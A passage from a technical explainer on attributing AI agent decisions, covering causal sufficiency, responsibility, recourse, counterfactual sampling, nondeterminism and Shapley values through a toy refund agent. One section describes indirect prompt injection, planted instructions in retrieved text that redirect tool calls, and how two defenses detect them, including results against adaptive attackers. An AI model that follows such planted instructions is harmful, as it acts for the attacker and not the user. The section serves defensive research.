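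An investigator can also look for sets of facts that would have been enough on their own. The minimal sufficient sets are AB, AC and BCD, each worth 5 points. BCD should interest an auditor most because it doesn't include the request. If its memory held high ratings for past refunds, this agent would refund a long-standing member with a late parcel even if the member hadn't asked. That is close to the fault that Qian and colleagues illustrated, and it isn't obvious from the list of points or from leave-one-out.

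Every sufficient set must share a fact with every flipping set. Otherwise one could delete the flipping set, leave the sufficient set untouched, and have an agent that both pays and doesn't pay. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly those that include at least one fact from every minimal flipping set and would no longer do so if any fact were removed (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). Including a fact from each of AB, AC, AD and BC requires A together with B or C, or else B, C and D, which gives the three sets above.

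According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to compute the flipping sets and use this relation to derive a smallest sufficient set from them than to search for that set directly. The derivation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, but modern solvers can handle it in practice.

Both papers define a sufficient set as one that fixes the choice whatever happens to the other facts. For the refund agent, we only need to check the case where all the other facts are absent, because adding facts never lowers the score. That isn't guaranteed for a language model. Deleting two passages might stop a call and deleting a third might bring it back, so an investigator who has tested a set of passages only on its own can't be sure it is sufficient in a longer context.

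### Causes that no single deletion reveals

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. By this test, none of the four facts caused the refund. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet most people would say that her throw broke the bottle.

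Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* handles such cases by defining an *actual cause* relative to a model of how the variables affect one another. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause if the result depends on it in some altered version of the situation, subject to conditions that exclude spurious dependence. If the membership were missing, the refund would depend on the request, because removing the request would lower the score from 7 to 4. If the request were missing, the refund would depend on the membership, because removing the membership would lower the score from 5 to 4. All four facts therefore count as causes.

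Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. A fact's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that fact. A fact that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the measure broadly matches the way people assign responsibility.

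In the refund case, each of the four facts becomes decisive once one other fact is deleted, so each gets 1/2. But this measure does depend on the cut-off, unlike integrated gradients, which split the credit 3:2:2:1 regardless of the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Request | Ratings | Late parcel | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4.5 (actual) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
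| 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a cut-off of 6.5, the agent pays only if the request, the ratings and the late parcel are all present, and the membership never changes its decision.

But responsibility depends only on the smallest number of other facts that must change before a given fact becomes decisive. At the actual cut-off, the request belongs to three of the four pairs that flip the decision and the membership to only one, yet both score 1/2. Shapley values, which are calculated from every combination, separate them. The score also doesn't identify which other fact has to change. An auditor who saw only that each fact scored 1/2 would not learn that deleting the ratings and the membership leaves the refund in place.

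The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model. If the model includes only who threw a rock, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and Suzy's responsibility can rise to 1. The same can happen with an agent that has two stored notes, either of which would lead it to issue a refund. If the agent opens one note and issues the refund without opening the other, the unopened note is not a cause, just as Billy's throw is not. To capture this, the investigator needs a variable for which note the agent opened, which the log of its tool calls can supply.

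Halpern's stricter 2015 definition lets an investigator hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The causes of the refund are then the pairs AB, AC, AD and BC, and each fact alone is only part of a cause. This seems better for an audit because it groups the facts that have to change together.

It also avoids an odd result when there are more than two options. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier definitions, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes the two people who voted for the loser causes of the victory, because we can imagine many of the winner's supporters switching to the newcomer. Similarly, adding a third tool to an agent's menu could make a passage that favored a rejected tool a "cause" of the agent's choice. Halpern argues only that a definition can be useful, not that he has found the one right definition.

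An auditor rarely knows an agent's exact cut-off. Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over the situations that a person considers possible, and they call the result blame when that person is the one who acted. An auditor could average over possible cut-offs in the same way. If cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.5 seem equally likely, the request has an expected responsibility of 3/4, while the other three facts each stay at 1/2.

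### Why useful advice has to jump

A customer may care less about what caused a decision than about what to change to get a different one next time. Researchers call this recourse. Customers in nearly the same position would also expect nearly the same advice, a property called robustness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both recourse and robustness.

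An attribution can be written as a list of weights φ(x), one for each feature of the input x. It is *recourse sensitive* if it points toward a helpful change in x whenever one exists within distance δ, the most that the person can manage. It is *robust* if it is continuous, so that small enough changes in x cause only small changes in φ(x). Under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and robust.

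For example, suppose an agent pays claims of up to €40 from a cash fund and claims of €60 or more through an insurer, and sends claims in between to slow manual review. Customers want immediate payment and can change their claim by up to €12. A customer who claims €45 can reach €40 but not €60, so the attribution must be negative to show that a lower claim would help. A customer who claims €55 can reach €60 but not €40, so it must be positive. If the attribution changes continuously, it must be zero at some claim between €48 and €52. Zero would wrongly indicate that no change helps, since customers in that range can reach either limit.

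The score behind this rule can be continuous. The agent could compute |x − 50| − 10 and pay immediately whenever the result is at least 0. The thresholds make the conflict sharp because only a change that crosses one of them changes the decision. Lowering a claim from €50 to €45 doesn't get it paid immediately, and a compromise between "claim €10 less" and "claim €10 more" leaves the claim unchanged. An explanation therefore has to choose one direction, and at €50 the two thresholds are equally near.

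Every continuous attribution method must fail to provide recourse in some cases. Fokkema and colleagues show this for SmoothGrad, using the function x² and a person who wants to increase its value. SmoothGrad gives an attribution of 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would increase the function. Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it is available, so a small change in the input can change them abruptly.

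The conflict disappears if the desired outcomes form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The refund score is linear, so it would meet this condition if the facts could be varied continuously. The smallest change that stops the refund would then reduce the request by 58 percent, the ratings and the late parcel by 39 percent each, and the membership by 19 percent, but a request can't be partly deleted in this way.

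With whole facts, the jumps return. Suppose that the points for membership grow slowly with its length, and that the explanation is the flipping set with the fewest points. For a customer whose membership earns 0.9 points, the explanation is the request and the membership. For one whose membership earns 1.1 points, it is the ratings and the late parcel. The two customers are almost identical, and their explanations have no fact in common. (The theorem itself concerns inputs that vary continuously, so it applies to text only by analogy.)

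Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options. Both of these customers would then get the same list: AB, AC, AD and BC. Such lists could become long for a real agent, but an auditor who compares many cases should still prefer them. With only one counterfactual per case, two customers could get different ones just because a tie was broken differently, and the auditor might think the agent had treated them differently.

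### Testing a tool call before it runs

Two systems from 2026 run counterfactual tests while an agent is working. Both defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent needs this material for its work, so developers can't just remove it. The systems check whether a proposed tool call depends on the user's request or on the retrieved material.

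Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run their test when an agent proposes an action with serious side effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. They delete the user's request and each tool result in turn, and measure

Δ(X) = log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without X),

divided by the length of the call in tokens. By default, the system flags any tool result with a higher Δ than the user's request. A second language model then rewrites the flagged result to remove instructions, the software blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses again. The blanking matters because the agent may already have made the planted instruction part of its plan. Without it, the average share of successful attacks rose from 0.29 to 1.75 percent.

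For closed models, Kim and colleagues compute the log-probabilities with a smaller stand-in, Gemma 3 12B. A stand-in is less of a problem for a defense than for an explanation, because we can judge a defense by the attacks it stops. The defense caught most attacks with stand-ins of more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all with stand-ins of more than 12 billion.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent's choice at each step by running the agent a second time with the same record of past actions but with all tool results rewritten. The rewriting turns structured data into ordinary prose and commands into third-person reports, and a stricter setting also weakens any reasons given for acting. The original call goes ahead only if the second run produces a matching call. To match, the tool's name must be the same, and the arguments must either be identical or pass a check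 by another language model of whether the call still fits the user's task.

He and colleagues rewrite the tool results instead of deleting them because the test needs the facts they contain. In the refund example, the ratings, the delivery record and the membership all come from the shop's own systems. Without them the score is 3, and the test would block a refund that the customer had asked for and the records supported. The rewriting is meant to keep the facts while preventing the text from acting as instructions. It isn't perfect, so the agent still acts on the original text and uses the rewritten version only for the test. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini act directly on the rewritten text, it completed 62 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 71 percent under the normal arrangement.

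Both teams tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The table shows their results for the benchmark's standard attack, a planted message that claims to come from the user.

| | CausalArmor | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without the defense | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Successful attacks with the defense | 0.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without the defense | 53.6% | 57.6% |
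| Ordinary tasks completed with the defense | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| Running time under attack, relative to no defense | 2.0× | 2.8× |

The comparison is only approximate, because He and colleagues measured running time under a different attack and left out cases in which the user had explicitly told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved text, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an attacker could edit. The gains on ordinary tasks probably don't mean that the tests make agents more capable, since both defenses lowered completion rates with other models. CausalArmor lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 93 to 87 percent, and AttriGuard lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 60 to 54 percent. When there was no attack, CausalArmor added only 22 to 30 percent to the running time, because it rewrites text only after an alarm.

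Stronger attackers did somewhat better. On the DoomArena benchmark, where the attacker follows the conversation and can alter the shop's database, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 percent. He et al. gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 7 percent of cases with Gemini and 10 percent with Llama, compared with 25 to 82 percent against the other defenses.

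The two tests respond differently to redundant causes. Suppose two emails contain the same planted instruction and either would be enough to trigger a payment. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so Δ is close to zero for both, just as leave-one-out gave zero to every fact in the refund case. If the user's request has nothing to do with the payment, its Δ is also close to zero, and tiny differences then decide whether CausalArmor raises an alarm. Operators can set a margin so that the system also flags results that score slightly below the request. This would catch the two emails, but the system would also rewrite more harmless text.

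Measuring log-probabilities helps when the redundancy is only partial. In the refund case, deleting the request makes a refund less likely but doesn't change the agent's choice.

Kim and colleagues discuss the related worry that an attacker could spread an instruction over several passages. In the multi-step attacks they examined, one passage still had a decisive effect, and they suggest testing groups of passages as future work. If the agent needs every part of a split instruction, leave-one-out handles it more easily than complete copies of an instruction, because deleting any part stops the call. With complete copies, the call still happens after any single deletion.

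AttriGuard should cope better with copies because it weakens all tool results at once. It has trouble when the planted goal overlaps with the user's own task. All the successful attacks in the 61 cases had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The agent could plausibly have visited it for more information anyway, so a mild hint was enough, and the agent still made the call after the tool results were rewritten. He et al. argue that the attribution is not wrong in such cases, because the user's task does support the call.

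That is reasonable if the only question is whether the call needed the attacker's commands. But if the agent still makes the call after the text is weakened, this shows only that the request and the weakened text were sufficient for it, and the original text may still have influenced the agent. If the agent no longer makes the call, that usually means something in the tool results was necessary, though random variation between runs can also prevent a call. To find out which result was necessary, an investigator would have to weaken them in smaller groups, and the number of combinations would again become a problem.

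## What does rerunning a random choice show?

In the counterfactual tests so far, the refund agent always made the same choice in the same context. Suppose it now samples its actions and pays a certain refund with probability 0.6. Two runs on the same context then disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If an investigator deletes the ratings from memory, reruns the agent once and sees no refund, the deletion may not be the reason.

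When an agent's choice is random, the effect of an edit to its context is the change in the distribution of its choices. If the agent issues a refund in 60 percent of runs with the original context and 50 percent with the edited one, the edit lowers the refund rate by 10 percentage points, regardless of what happened in any single run.

### How much identical runs differ

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60 percent of the time.

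Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. An investigator who counts every changed argument as a flip would find effects almost everywhere, so it helps to decide beforehand which differences matter.

Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top option. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a support agent looks up an order with probability 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software takes the top-ranked token.

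Refusals vary too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random number generator). Another language model labeled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label across their 20 replies. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable.

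Some of this variation comes from the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge scored the same recorded runs three times for agents built on two models, and the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Rerunning the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the judge added about as much noise as the agents did. An investigator can measure the judge's share by having it label the same output several times.

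### Holding the luck fixed

An auditor may still want to know whether a particular refund would have happened without the ratings. Refund rates of 60 and 50 percent don't settle this, and researchers disagree about what the question means.

One reading is that we should run the agent again on the edited context, which gives a refund with probability 0.5. The other is that we should also keep the random draws from the original run. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently developed methods for the second reading. They reserve the word "counterfactual" for it and call a fresh run on the edited context an intervention.

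To keep the luck fixed, one has to separate it from the model's scores. Both teams use the Gumbel-max method, named after a probability distribution. For each option a, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise, G(a) = −ln(−ln u). It adds the noise to the option's logit and takes the option with the highest total:

choice = the option a with the largest z(a) + G(a).

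This rule selects each option with exactly its softmax probability, as ordinary sampling does. But once we know the noise, the logits determine the choice. To find what the agent would have done in an edited context, we recompute the logits, add the same noise and again pick the option with the highest total.

For a refund with probability 0.6, the logits could be 0.41 for paying and 0 for not paying. If the noise is 0.9 for paying and 0.2 for not paying, the totals are 1.31 and 0.2, so the agent pays. If an edit then lowers the logit for paying to 0, making the two options equally likely, the totals become 0.9 and 0.2, and the agent still pays. With noise of 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the agent would have paid before the edit (0.71 against 0.5) but not after it (0.3 against 0.5).

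Chatzi and colleagues recover the noise by storing the random number generator's state at every token. If the investigator keeps the first part of the model's output and regenerates the rest, reusing the original seed would give the first regenerated token the noise used for the first token of the original output.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise afterwards from the text. The chosen token must have had the highest total of logit plus noise, so they draw a value for that total, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this method gives a probability instead of a single answer.

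Keeping the noise fixed can reveal side effects of a change to a model. Ravfogel and colleagues altered GPT2-XL, an older open-weight model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the same noise to regenerate 75 sentences in which it had placed the museum in Paris. About 55 percent of the new sentences mentioned Rome, but other details often changed too.

Chatzi and colleagues changed a name in a generated story from "Captain Lyra" to "Captain Maeve". With the noise fixed, the story at first continued word for word as before, then diverged. Across 4,000 regenerated texts, fixed noise kept the wording closer to the original than fresh noise did.

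### One refund under both readings

Suppose deleting the ratings lowers the probability of a refund from 0.6 to 0.5. With only two options, the Gumbel-max method works like drawing a single random number R between 0 and 1. The agent pays the refund if R is below 0.6 in the original context, and if R is below 0.5 in the edited one. If it did pay, R was below 0.6, so the probability that it would still have paid after the edit is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If it did not pay, R was at least 0.6, so it would not have paid after the edit either.

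The table shows what happens to 100 original runs, on average.

| | Refunds after the edit, among 60 runs that paid | Refunds after the edit, among 40 runs that did not pay | Total refunds after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Fixed noise | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Both readings give the same average effect, a drop of 10 refunds per 100 runs. With fresh runs, 30 refunds disappear and 20 new ones appear, whereas with fixed noise, 10 disappear and none appear.

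### Beckers's objections

Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the fresh run is the right general reading. If sampling is truly random, knowing that the agent paid in one context doesn't help us infer what it would have done in another. This reading also works for any closed model, because it only requires running the model again.

One problem with fixed noise is that the agent's probabilities alone don't determine the answer. Another sampler could pay if R is below 0.6 in the original context and if R is at least 0.5 in the edited one. Its refund rates would also be 60 and 50 percent, but only one in six of its refunds would still be paid after the edit, because R would have to be between 0.5 and 0.6. Depending on the sampler, the probability that this refund would still be paid can be anything from 0.17 to 0.83. Beckers constructs a case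 in which the answer can be either 0 or 1.

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. accept that other samplers would give other answers. Chatzi et al. chose Gumbel-max because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the choice stays the same if an edit raises the chosen option's probability by at least as large a factor as any other option's. For example, an edit that raised the probability of a refund from 0.6 to 0.7 could never cancel a refund. This property seems reasonable, and it excludes the odd sampler above.

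But Gumbel-max also makes assumptions that stability doesn't require. Beckers gives an example with three options, which could be escalating a case, paying a refund and offering store credit. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the agent pays the refund. An edit then makes a refund impossible and changes the probabilities of escalation and store credit to 0.4 and 0.6. A fresh run follows these probabilities, but Gumbel-max gives 0.35 and 0.65. Nothing about the original refund favored store credit over escalation, since the two had been equally likely.

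An investigator could avoid choosing a sampler by using the one the software ran. Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. If the software took its seed from the clock, for example, the same question could have different answers on different days.

Fixed noise also makes counterfactual explanations harder to find, because it favors the original choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that fixing the noise always raises the probability of the token the model originally produced. In the refund case, deleting the ratings changes the outcome with probability 0.5 in a fresh run, but only 0.17 with fixed noise.

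A fresh run can change the outcome even when the edit has no effect. If an investigator added a blank line that left all the probabilities unchanged, a fresh run would still fail to repeat the refund 40 percent of the time, while a rerun with the noise fixed would always repeat it. The 50 percent failure rate after deleting the ratings therefore means little until we subtract that 40 percent, which again gives the 10-point shift.

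Beckers also shows how to add stability without Gumbel-max. The rule excludes every alternative whose probability did not grow by a larger factor than the original choice's, then rescales the rest. In the refund example, if the agent originally paid, both options remain possible and it would pay again with probability 0.5. If it did not pay, the rule excludes a refund. Since the agent originally paid with probability 0.6, the average probability of a refund is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, although the agent pays half the time in the edited context. This version therefore can't measure the average effect of an edit.

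Fresh runs suit questions about the agent's tendency, such as whether a shop should remove old ratings from memory, because they measure the change in the refund rate without assuming anything about the sampler. To explain one past refund, it is better to keep the noise fixed, which separates the effect of the ratings from the randomness in that run. However, an auditor who doesn't know how the software sampled should report the range from 0.17 to 0.83, or state that 0.83 assumes Gumbel-max.

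### How many runs are enough?

With a limited number of runs, an investigator can only estimate a refund rate. If the agent pays in a share p of n runs, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the true rate is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose the agent pays the refund in 20 of 30 runs on the original context and in 10 of 30 on the edited one. The Wilson intervals for the two rates are about 0.49 to 0.81 and 0.19 to 0.51. They overlap slightly, but the investigator needs an interval for the *difference* between the rates. The difference is about 0.33, give or take 0.24. This interval excludes zero, so the edit probably lowered the refund rate, though the drop could be anywhere from about 9 to 57 percentage points.

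That last interval uses the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Combining the two Wilson intervals instead gives a drop of 8 to 53 points, which supports the same conclusion. Shah uses Wilson intervals for single rates and estimates the uncertainty of a difference by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs.

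The normal approximation fails when all runs agree. If the agent pays the refund in 30 of 30 runs, the approximation gives an interval of zero width at 100 percent. The Wilson interval extends down to 89 percent, so the agent might still withhold one refund in ten.

Small shifts take many more runs to detect. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed on each version of the context to detect a shift in a rate near 50 percent. It assumes a test that detects a real shift of the given size four times out of five (80 percent power) and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no shift.

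| Shift in the refund rate | Runs on each context |
|---|---|
| 35 points | 31 |
| 20 points | 97 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

Testing each of 40 passages for a 10-point effect would take about 16,000 runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, about two passages would probably appear to matter even if none did. It makes sense to look for likely candidates first with a method that takes less compute, then rerun the agent on new samples for only those.

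If a single token decides between a tool call and a reply, and the investigator can see the token probabilities, one pass through the model gives the probability of a call without rerunning it. This doesn't work if the model first writes out its reasoning, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to sample.

The other way is to use the same noise for the original and edited contexts, so that any difference between the two choices comes from the edit. In the refund example, the choices differ in 10 percent of pairs, and about 80 pairs are enough to detect the shift. Pairing doesn't change the average effect, so it is useful even to someone who rejects the fixed-noise reading. Shah leaves pairing to future work because it is hard to match the noise once two runs have produced different text.

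Averages over many tasks need fewer repetitions of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical single passes through the benchmark. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis showed that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 passes and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those passes amount to 4,500 and 18,000 runs, and they still don't give a precise estimate for any one task.

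### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

If temperature 0 made a model fully deterministic, one run per context would be enough, and both readings of "would have" would give the same answer. But setting the temperature to 0 also changes the agent under study. An agent that pays with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 would always pay at temperature 0, and an edit that lowered the probability to 0.55 would appear to have no effect. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a coding agent solved 31.4 percent of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0.

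Temperature 0 also does not remove all variation in practice. Larsen found more than one label for 5 to 12 percent of prompts at that setting, partly because of the judge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces such variation mainly to how servers group requests.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split up the same sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the logits. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks higher, and all the text after that token can then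 differ.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 started to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

These rounding differences matter most for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities and found that it was significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. They are therefore unlikely to change a confident tool call if the context is the same. They are more likely to change a long chain of reasoning before the call, because it contains many tokens and one early change can alter the rest. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*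 reports this problem especially for reasoning models, and finds that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the answers.

Engineers can prevent variation from batching by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 of its model's answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, but operators have to switch it on.

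Making one user's answer repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one such request slowed a whole batch of 11 and cut the server's output by 56 percent. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the computation always has the same shape, and generates 15 to 324 percent more text per second than the batch-invariant approach.

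*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, without batching, and found that answers could still change when the server reused stored computations from an earlier request with the same beginning. This could easily affect agents, because the context at each step usually repeats most of the context from the previous step.

An investigator can avoid much of this by running the model on their own machine. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed repeated its actions exactly when it handled one request at a time. For hosted models, Shah's tool reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. An investigator testing a hosted agent should therefore rerun the original context as often as the edited one, even at temperature 0, and alternate between the two so that changes in server load affect both equally.

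## How can credit be divided among causes that act together?

Suppose again that the refund agent always makes the same choice in the same context. It still pays the refund if any one of the four facts is deleted, but not if all four are. Deleting facts one at a time therefore gives each fact zero credit, even though together they led to the payment. Shapley values assign this credit by measuring the effect of adding each fact to many partial contexts, not just the effect of removing it from the full one.

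The Shapley value of fact i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of facts and the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in value when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With four facts, this share is 1/4 if S is empty or contains all three other facts, and 1/12 if S contains one or two.

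According to *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026), no other formula has all four of these properties. The credits add up to the difference in value between having all the facts and having none (efficiency, called completeness for integrated gradients). Facts that contribute equally to every coalition get equal credit (symmetry). A fact that never changes the value gets no credit (the dummy property). If one value function is the sum of two others, each fact's credit under it is the sum of its credits under those two (linearity), so an auditor can average credits over many cases.

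The formula uses no derivative, only the difference between two runs, which can be 0 or 1. Every order of the four facts starts without a refund and ends with one, so at least one fact must change the decision when it is added. Leave-one-out misses this change because it tests only the last step of each order, when the decision is already to refund.

### Which fact tips the decision?

A coalition's value is 1 if the agent pays the refund and 0 if it doesn't. For each fact, the table lists the coalitions that lead to a refund only when that fact is added. A is the request, B the ratings, C the late parcel and D the membership.

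| Fact | Coalitions it tips | Shapley value | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request (A) | B, C, BC, BD, CD | 5/12 | 3/8 |
| Ratings (B) | A, AD, CD | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Late parcel (C) | A, AD, BD | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Membership (D) | BC | 1/12 | 1/8 |

For example, adding the request to the ratings raises the score from 2 to 5, which is enough for a refund. The membership changes the decision only when the agent has the ratings and the late parcel but no request, because the score then rises from 4 to 5. Every coalition in the table has one or two members and therefore a weight of 1/12, so the credits are in the ratio 5:3:3:1.

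If the target is the score rather than the decision, each fact adds its own points in every order, so the Shapley values are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The request carries three times as many points as the membership but gets five times as much credit for the decision. This difference comes from the cut-off, and other cut-offs could divide the credit differently.

| Cut-off | Request | Ratings | Late parcel | Membership |
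|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4.5 (actual) | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 5.5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 6.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a threshold of 5.5, a refund requires the request and any two of the other facts. The membership then has the same effect on the decision as the ratings, so it gets the same credit even though it is worth half the points.

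An auditor who asks why the agent refunded a particular customer can use credit for the decision, but credit for the score is a better guide to what pushes the agent toward refunds in general.

### Estimating the values

An investigator can run all 16 coalitions of four facts, but not every coalition of 40 passages. The usual shortcut is to put the passages in random orders. For each order, the investigator adds the passages one at a time, runs the agent after each addition, and credits each passage with the change it produced. Averaging these credits over many orders estimates the Shapley values. For example, when the refund agent's facts are added in the order membership, ratings, request, late parcel, its scores are 1, 3, 6 and 8, so the request gets the credit for that order.

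With 100 random orders, the estimate for the request would be about 0.42, give or take 0.10. Reducing that margin to 0.02 would take about 2,300 orders. For 40 passages, 100 orders require about 3,900 runs, since each order has 39 partial contexts to test. If adding a passage never cancels a refund, the investigator can find the passage that triggers the refund in each order by repeated halving, which takes about six runs instead of 39. This condition isn't guaranteed to hold for a language model, so it makes sense to check a few orders in full.

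If the agent samples its actions, one run per partial context is still enough. The results are noisier, but their average approaches the Shapley value of the refund *probability*.

*SkillShapley* (2026) divides credit among the steps of a written procedure that an agent follows. Because agent runs are slow and costly, and many partial contexts give the same result, it uses an approximation that reuses stored results and accounts for saturation.

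### The same problem in voting

The refund agent works like a committee in which A has three votes, B and C have two each, D has one, and a motion needs five votes. Political scientists measure power in such committees with the Shapley-Shubik index, which is the chance that a member casts the deciding vote when members join in a random order. This index equals the Shapley value when a refund counts as 1 and no refund counts as 0.

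Voting weights can be a poor guide to power. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes when a motion needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so all three have equal power. In the European Economic Community of 1957, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other members' votes were all even, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's vote never mattered. Likewise, the membership never affects the decision when the refund cut-off is 6.5.

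The Banzhaf value is a common alternative to the Shapley value. It gives every coalition of the other facts the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With the refund's four facts, a fact's value is therefore the number of coalitions where adding it changes the decision, divided by eight. The values are 5/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. These are also the slopes that came from deleting facts at random when each was kept with probability 0.5. Averaging such slopes over all probabilities from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values.

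The two methods agree on the ratio 5:3:3:1 only because every tipped coalition has one or two members. At a cut-off of 5.5, the request gets three times as much Shapley credit as each of the other facts, but twice as much Banzhaf credit. With 40 passages, the two weightings differ greatly. Most coalitions contain about 20 passages, so the Banzhaf value describes the agent's behavior with roughly half its context, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size.

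Banzhaf values lack efficiency. The values for the refund add up to 1.5, so they aren't shares of a single payment. Sarpe and colleagues still prefer them when results are noisy or there are many players, because they are more robust to noise and easier to estimate.

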